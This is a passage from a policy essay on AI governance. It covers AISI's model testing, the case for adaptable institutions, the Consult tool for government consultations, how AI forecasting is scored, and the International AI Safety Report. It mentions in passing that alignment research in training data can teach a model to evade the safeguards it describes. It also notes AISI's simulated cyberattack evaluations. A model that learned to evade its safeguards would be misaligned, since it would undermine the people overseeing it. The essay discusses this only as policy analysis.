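Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help private British firms become trusted testers, and that it set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, which the national accreditation service could use to certify firms. They also want it to work on ways to verify what AI developers and AI agents are doing. These are good uses of its expertise, and most of them don't need US approval. But they would take up the time of AISI's existing technical staff, whom Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching. AISI would also be a less convincing judge of testing methods if it lost access to the newest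 models.

### Standing competence or fixed rules

There is a case for institutions like AISI even without knowing what AI will do next. Watney argues in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that governing AI will consist of many choices made as the facts change, and that no master plan will settle the matter. The title comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1955 considered and rejected the obvious grand solutions to dangerous technology.

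Watney's main reason is that people don't yet know which technical limits are worth enforcing. He writes that two or three years ago, AI safety researchers generally favoured including alignment research in training data so that models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that it should be left out, because it can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. A law based on the earlier view would now require something that many researchers consider harmful.

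He therefore wants institutions that can notice when they are wrong and have the authority, money and technical staff to change course. He estimates that a CAISI able to carry out the administration's AI plan would cost about $84 million a year. That is more than eight times what the United States spends on CAISI and almost exactly what Britain spends on AISI. He blames the gap largely on inertia and a lack of political attention.

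Watney wants people to work out policies now, down to the legislative language, and build support for them in more than one party, rather than have governments wait for better information. Major laws tend to come in bursts after a shock, and nobody can schedule such a moment. The United States created NASA within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik and wrote most of its biosecurity rules soon after the 2001 anthrax attacks. Britain may have come close to such a moment in November, when a cyberattack forced the work and pensions department to take services offline. According to Burnham, the attackers had used AI tools.

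Watney has a stake in this argument, since he recently joined the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving to build a team that will strengthen such institutions. AISI's record still supports him. It revised its estimate of the doubling time within three months, faster than most legislatures could have amended a statute, and then reported that new models had outpaced the revised estimate.

An institution can be right every time and still have no effect. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and publish them within six months. The levels would be modeled on the US Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, which would face legal consequences for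 hiding known risks. According to the proposal, without agreed levels regulators can't set requirements and examiners have nothing to enforce.

Another reason to fix some rules early is that people find it hardest to agree on restraint when a lot of money depends on the decision. A rule restrains a company only if somebody else has to agree to change it, and Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause without anyone else's consent.

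How long a law stays useful depends on what it specifies. Suppose Parliament had passed a law in January 2026 requiring special safeguards for any model able to complete The Last Ones. It would have applied to Mythos Preview in April, which seems right. By December it would have treated a model that completes the easy network three times in ten the same as one that breaks into Zero Energy every time. A law that gave AISI 30 days with each new model before its release in Britain would not have needed updating as models improved, and AISI could have kept changing the tests. Parliament could similarly require accidents to be reported, or decide who can delay a release, and leave the technical thresholds to people who can revise them.

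Even that law could only have made access a condition of selling a model in Britain. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so AISI would still have needed Anthropic's consent, and probably Washington's, to test it.

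## Machine forecasts and advice in government

Besides testing AI models, officials spend far more time reading what the public writes to them, forecasting what will happen, and advising ministers. AI can now help with all three of these larger tasks, but voters hold ministers responsible for the results, so somebody in government has to know how far to trust the AI's work.

### Sorting what the public wrote

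The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, in which anyone can comment on a proposed policy. Some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials or outside consultants usually read a sample to find the common themes, then read everything and record which themes each response contains. Consult, a tool built by the government's own AI unit, does this sorting with a language model. DSIT's *Consult*, the science department's public record of the tool from May 2025, lists six steps:

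1. Add background to each consultation question, so that the model knows what the government is proposing.
2. Classify each response as for or against.
3. Find themes in batches of responses.
4. Merge the batches' themes into one list without duplicates.
5. Reword the themes neutrally, so that supporters and opponents can share one.
6. Match each response to its themes, with a reason.

Officials can edit the list of themes before the last step and correct the matches after it.

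The tool's first live use was in a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures in early 2025. The consultation drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) compared Consult's matches with the officials' corrected versions in *Consult Evaluation*. They work for the unit that built the tool, so this was not an independent test.

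They used the F1 score, which penalises both wrong themes and missed ones. Suppose Consult finds two themes in a response, and an official keeps both and adds a third. Precision, the share of Consult's themes that are right, is 2/2. Recall, the share of the right themes that Consult found, is 2/3. The score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.667 / 1.667 = 0.8

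The Scottish average was 0.76, and officials left the themes of 60% of responses unchanged. People also disagree with each other about themes, so the table shows how closely they matched. The figures for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry, come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

| Test | Consult compared with people | People compared with people |
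|---|---|---|
| Early test, 600 responses | Matched a senior adviser's themes 62% of the time | Two other advisers matched hers or his 70% to 73% of the time |
| Scottish consultation | F1 of 0.76 | F1 of 0.81, from an earlier evaluation |
| Water Commission, over 50,000 responses | F1 of 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups | F1 of 0.74 between the groups |

Consult seems to sort about as consistently as people do. Its Scottish score is probably too high, because officials saw its answer before they gave their own. The government announced that Consult agreed with at least one of the two water groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Consult had two chances to agree. A tool that matched each group independently 60% of the time would match at least one 84% of the time.

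Makinson and colleagues argue that ministers care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts, and that the corrections barely changed the rankings. That is a generous reading, because in four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places, and in another the top two swapped. Consult had found its top theme in 318 responses and its second in 277, while officials counted 250 and 329.

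The time saved is harder to dispute. Consult sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At 23 seconds per response, the median in Scotland, they would have checked about 3,400 responses, or 7% of the total, so they presumably checked a sample. Checking everything would have taken about 320 hours. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the local government ministry MHCLG, reports that a smaller trial in Cambridge with a different tool cut the analysis of planning responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes.

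Officials still did a good deal by hand. Four Scottish officials revised the themes over several rounds, for example splitting one about all legally protected groups into a theme for each group. They found this exhausting, and Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process couldn't continue in that form. Six officials then checked the matches. The Water Commission's team separately read, in detail, the responses from organisations with a stake in the industry, and people wrote the recommendations.

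Consult was worst at flagging responses that its list of themes didn't cover. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while officials used it 793 times, sometimes by mistake. This matters because a single response can contain a fact that nobody in the department knew, and a count of themes won't reveal it. Counts will also be less informative if people start submitting machine-written responses in bulk, as they have with papers on arXiv.

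Researchers can also use AI to look for opinions that nobody submitted. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 11 experienced policy researchers tried a tool that extracts themes from Reddit posts. They considered it a quick, rough input to their work, and some distrusted it because Reddit users don't represent the population. Liu and colleagues then applied the method to about 5.5 million posts on AI's economic effects and to 1,058 interviews that a chatbot held with a diverse sample of Americans. It found many of the themes in authoritative reports, as well as others that the reports lacked. The overlap shows that the method can find what experts already know. It is harder to tell whether the additional themes were early warnings or noise, so for now the method is best for deciding what to investigate.

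### How to score a forecast

Forecasts are easier to judge than policy advice because eventually the event happens or it doesn't. The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the city will cap rents by June. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the city does and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

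Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% and says so expects an average score of 0.16 (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64). Claiming to be certain would raise it to 0.20.

Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 they scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, which compares human and AI forecasts, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. Lower scores are better, and these are equivalent to missing by 28 and 32 percentage points, respectively, on every question.

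### Bots catch up with professionals

On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth. The competition had hundreds of entrants and included questions about the oil price and limits on data centres. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, whereas one AI company produces a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars.

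The Cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. Metaculus makes a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, which it chooses by their results on other questions. As Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains, it hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. The score for a yes-or-no question that ends in yes is:

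100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

In the second quarter of 2025, bots averaged −20.03 against professional forecasters, which is roughly like giving 57% to something that then happened when the professionals gave it 70%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the average had reached −0.26 by summer 2026, equivalent to 69.8% against 70%. The remaining gap could easily be chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

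The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters is less well supported. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made this claim in July, but the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relied on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update more often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is reasonable.

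ForecastBench also shows entrants the current prediction market price for some questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that no entrant, human or machine, was reliably more accurate than that price. A minister can look up a market price for free, so she needs help with questions that no market covers.

### Why a good record may not predict a crisis

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known answers are mostly the shortest-term ones. Governments worry more about rare events, for which the less accurate adviser can have the better track record. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, and one adviser forecasts 5% every year while another forecasts 1%. There is about a 60% chance that ten years pass without the disaster (0.95 to the tenth power), and in that case the second adviser has the better Brier score.

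A forecaster's record on ordinary questions helps in judging its forecasts of rare events only if the same skill applies to both. Bots do well partly because they can look up how often similar events have happened, but for an unprecedented event there may be little to look up. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, and the two groups disagreed widely about the danger from AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025, so their records gave little reason to prefer either group's view of the long term.

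Policy questions are also usually conditional. The city wants to know how rents will change if it caps them, compared with if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts expect only gradual improvement. Even an accurate answer may not show what effect a cap has, since cities may cap rents because rents are already rising. The institute is testing whether AIs can distinguish causation from correlation in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one decision changed.

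AI progress has been particularly hard to predict. Early in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. In September, OpenAI announced its proof of one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Building a record before anyone needs it

Machine forecasts can still be useful to governments, but officials need to start learning where they work before a crisis. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the results from 99 questions were consistent with a true average for the bots anywhere from about 4.9 points below the professionals' to 2.4 points above it. Metaculus would have needed roughly 830 questions to detect a gap as small as the 1.25 points it observed. A ministry could collect that many over a few quiet years, but not in the first week of an epidemic.

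A health ministry could start by recording machine forecasts of hospital admissions, vaccine deliveries and staff absences each week, before the outcomes are known. Its own epidemiologists would forecast the same things without seeing the machine's answers. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does something similar for politics, presenting forecasts and reasons from three AI companies alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community.

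The ministry should publish every result, because a company that runs twenty bots can advertise only the one that scored well by chance. When the ministry adopts a new model, it should also keep the old version running for a while, since the old model's record doesn't show how accurate the new one is.

A named official should remain responsible for each decision. DSIT's record of Consult names the director of the AI unit as the tool's senior responsible owner, but the official who uses the output matters more. If she rejects a forecast, she should write down her own probability so the ministry can later check whether overruling the machine helped. This would give her a reason to take the forecasts seriously without having to follow them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies thinks using forecasts may now be harder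 than making them accurate.

This is the easiest form of the buy-in that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend, and some customers may be ready for it. The forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

Australia's government had no such arrangement when it paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review its system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. Soon after the employment department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used GPT-4o, and it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

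Consult also ran on GPT-4o at the time, so a bad model doesn't explain the difference. Consult had the easier job of sorting text that people had written, and officials knew they were checking a machine's work. The Australian department apparently thought it was buying the work of experts. It could have had someone look up every reference in a day or two. Once the false references came to light, readers couldn't tell how carefully anyone had checked the rest, even if the recommendations were sound.

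### Does AI weaken the institutions that use it?

In a draft paper, *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that the design of AI systems is incompatible with the institutions democracy depends on, including universities, a free press and the rule of law. Better checking would not satisfy them, because they think AI erodes expertise, decision-making structures and human connection even when it works as intended (summarised in Hendrix, 2026, *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*).

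Using Consult is a form of deskilling, because an official who approves a list of themes every 23 seconds learns less about what people fear and which arguments they find convincing than one who reads 2,000 responses. It also weakens accountability, because a department can't honestly tell a citizen that it considered her response if only a machine read it. DSIT acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about this.

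One reply is that the old process was often worse. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that departments frequently paid outside consultants up to £100,000 per consultation and waited months, so officials weren't necessarily learning from the responses anyway. In the early test of Consult, the human advisers made procedural mistakes, such as skipping part of a response, on 2.4% of responses. Scottish officials also said Consult left them more time to work out what the findings meant, though only a handful were interviewed.

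Another objection is that the argument would also count against surveys and official statistics, which governments have used for generations and which also replace individual voices with counts. Hartzog and Silbey could answer that a statistician can explain how she got her figures, while DSIT admits that the model's reasoning is opaque. That answer is strong against a machine that recommends a policy but weaker against Consult, because an official can open any response and check whether the themes assigned to it fit.

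The claim that AI destroys institutions by design therefore looks too strong, but institutions do drift in the way it describes. The Scottish officials wanted to stop checking every response, and afterwards they thought they should have changed the machine's themes less. Both views are sensible, but if every department acts on them for ten years, few officials will read what the public writes. A department could resist this by having the officials in charge of a policy read 200 random responses in full before they see any themes, which would take less than seven hours at two minutes each.

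### Advice from a hundred experts

The *International AI Safety Report* is an example of the slow alternative. Bengio and colleagues had a writing team of over 30, guidance from more than 100 experts, and a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Fourteen staff at AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran the secretariat. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts, and then the panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups reviewed a combined draft. The report makes no policy recommendations.

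Any annual description of what AI can do will be out of date for much of the year. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, and the report came out a year later. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated for this period, the length of cyber task that AI could complete grew almost sixfold over that year. The report describes leading systems as struggling to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, but two months after publication, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack. The report also cites gold-medal results on problems from a mathematics competition for school students, and seven months later OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The two shorter updates that the team published in autumn 2025 only partly solve this problem.

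AI could speed up the literature search and the drafting, but it can't do much to speed up the review by 30 governments, which is a large part of what makes the report useful. The writers included two people from Forethought, which expects AI to cause explosively fast progress, and Sayash Kapoor, who doesn't. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Governments reading the report know that people who disagree this much have argued over the text. A model could write a similar document overnight, perhaps a more accurate one, but no government would have agreed to treat it as common ground.

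The slow process therefore suits the parts that change slowly, such as how to manage risks and what evidence to demand. The same team could publish a short monthly update on capabilities that AI drafts and two or three experts check. The 2026 edition also draws on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If the next edition scored the forecasts whose outcomes are known by then, governments would have some evidence of how far to trust the rest.
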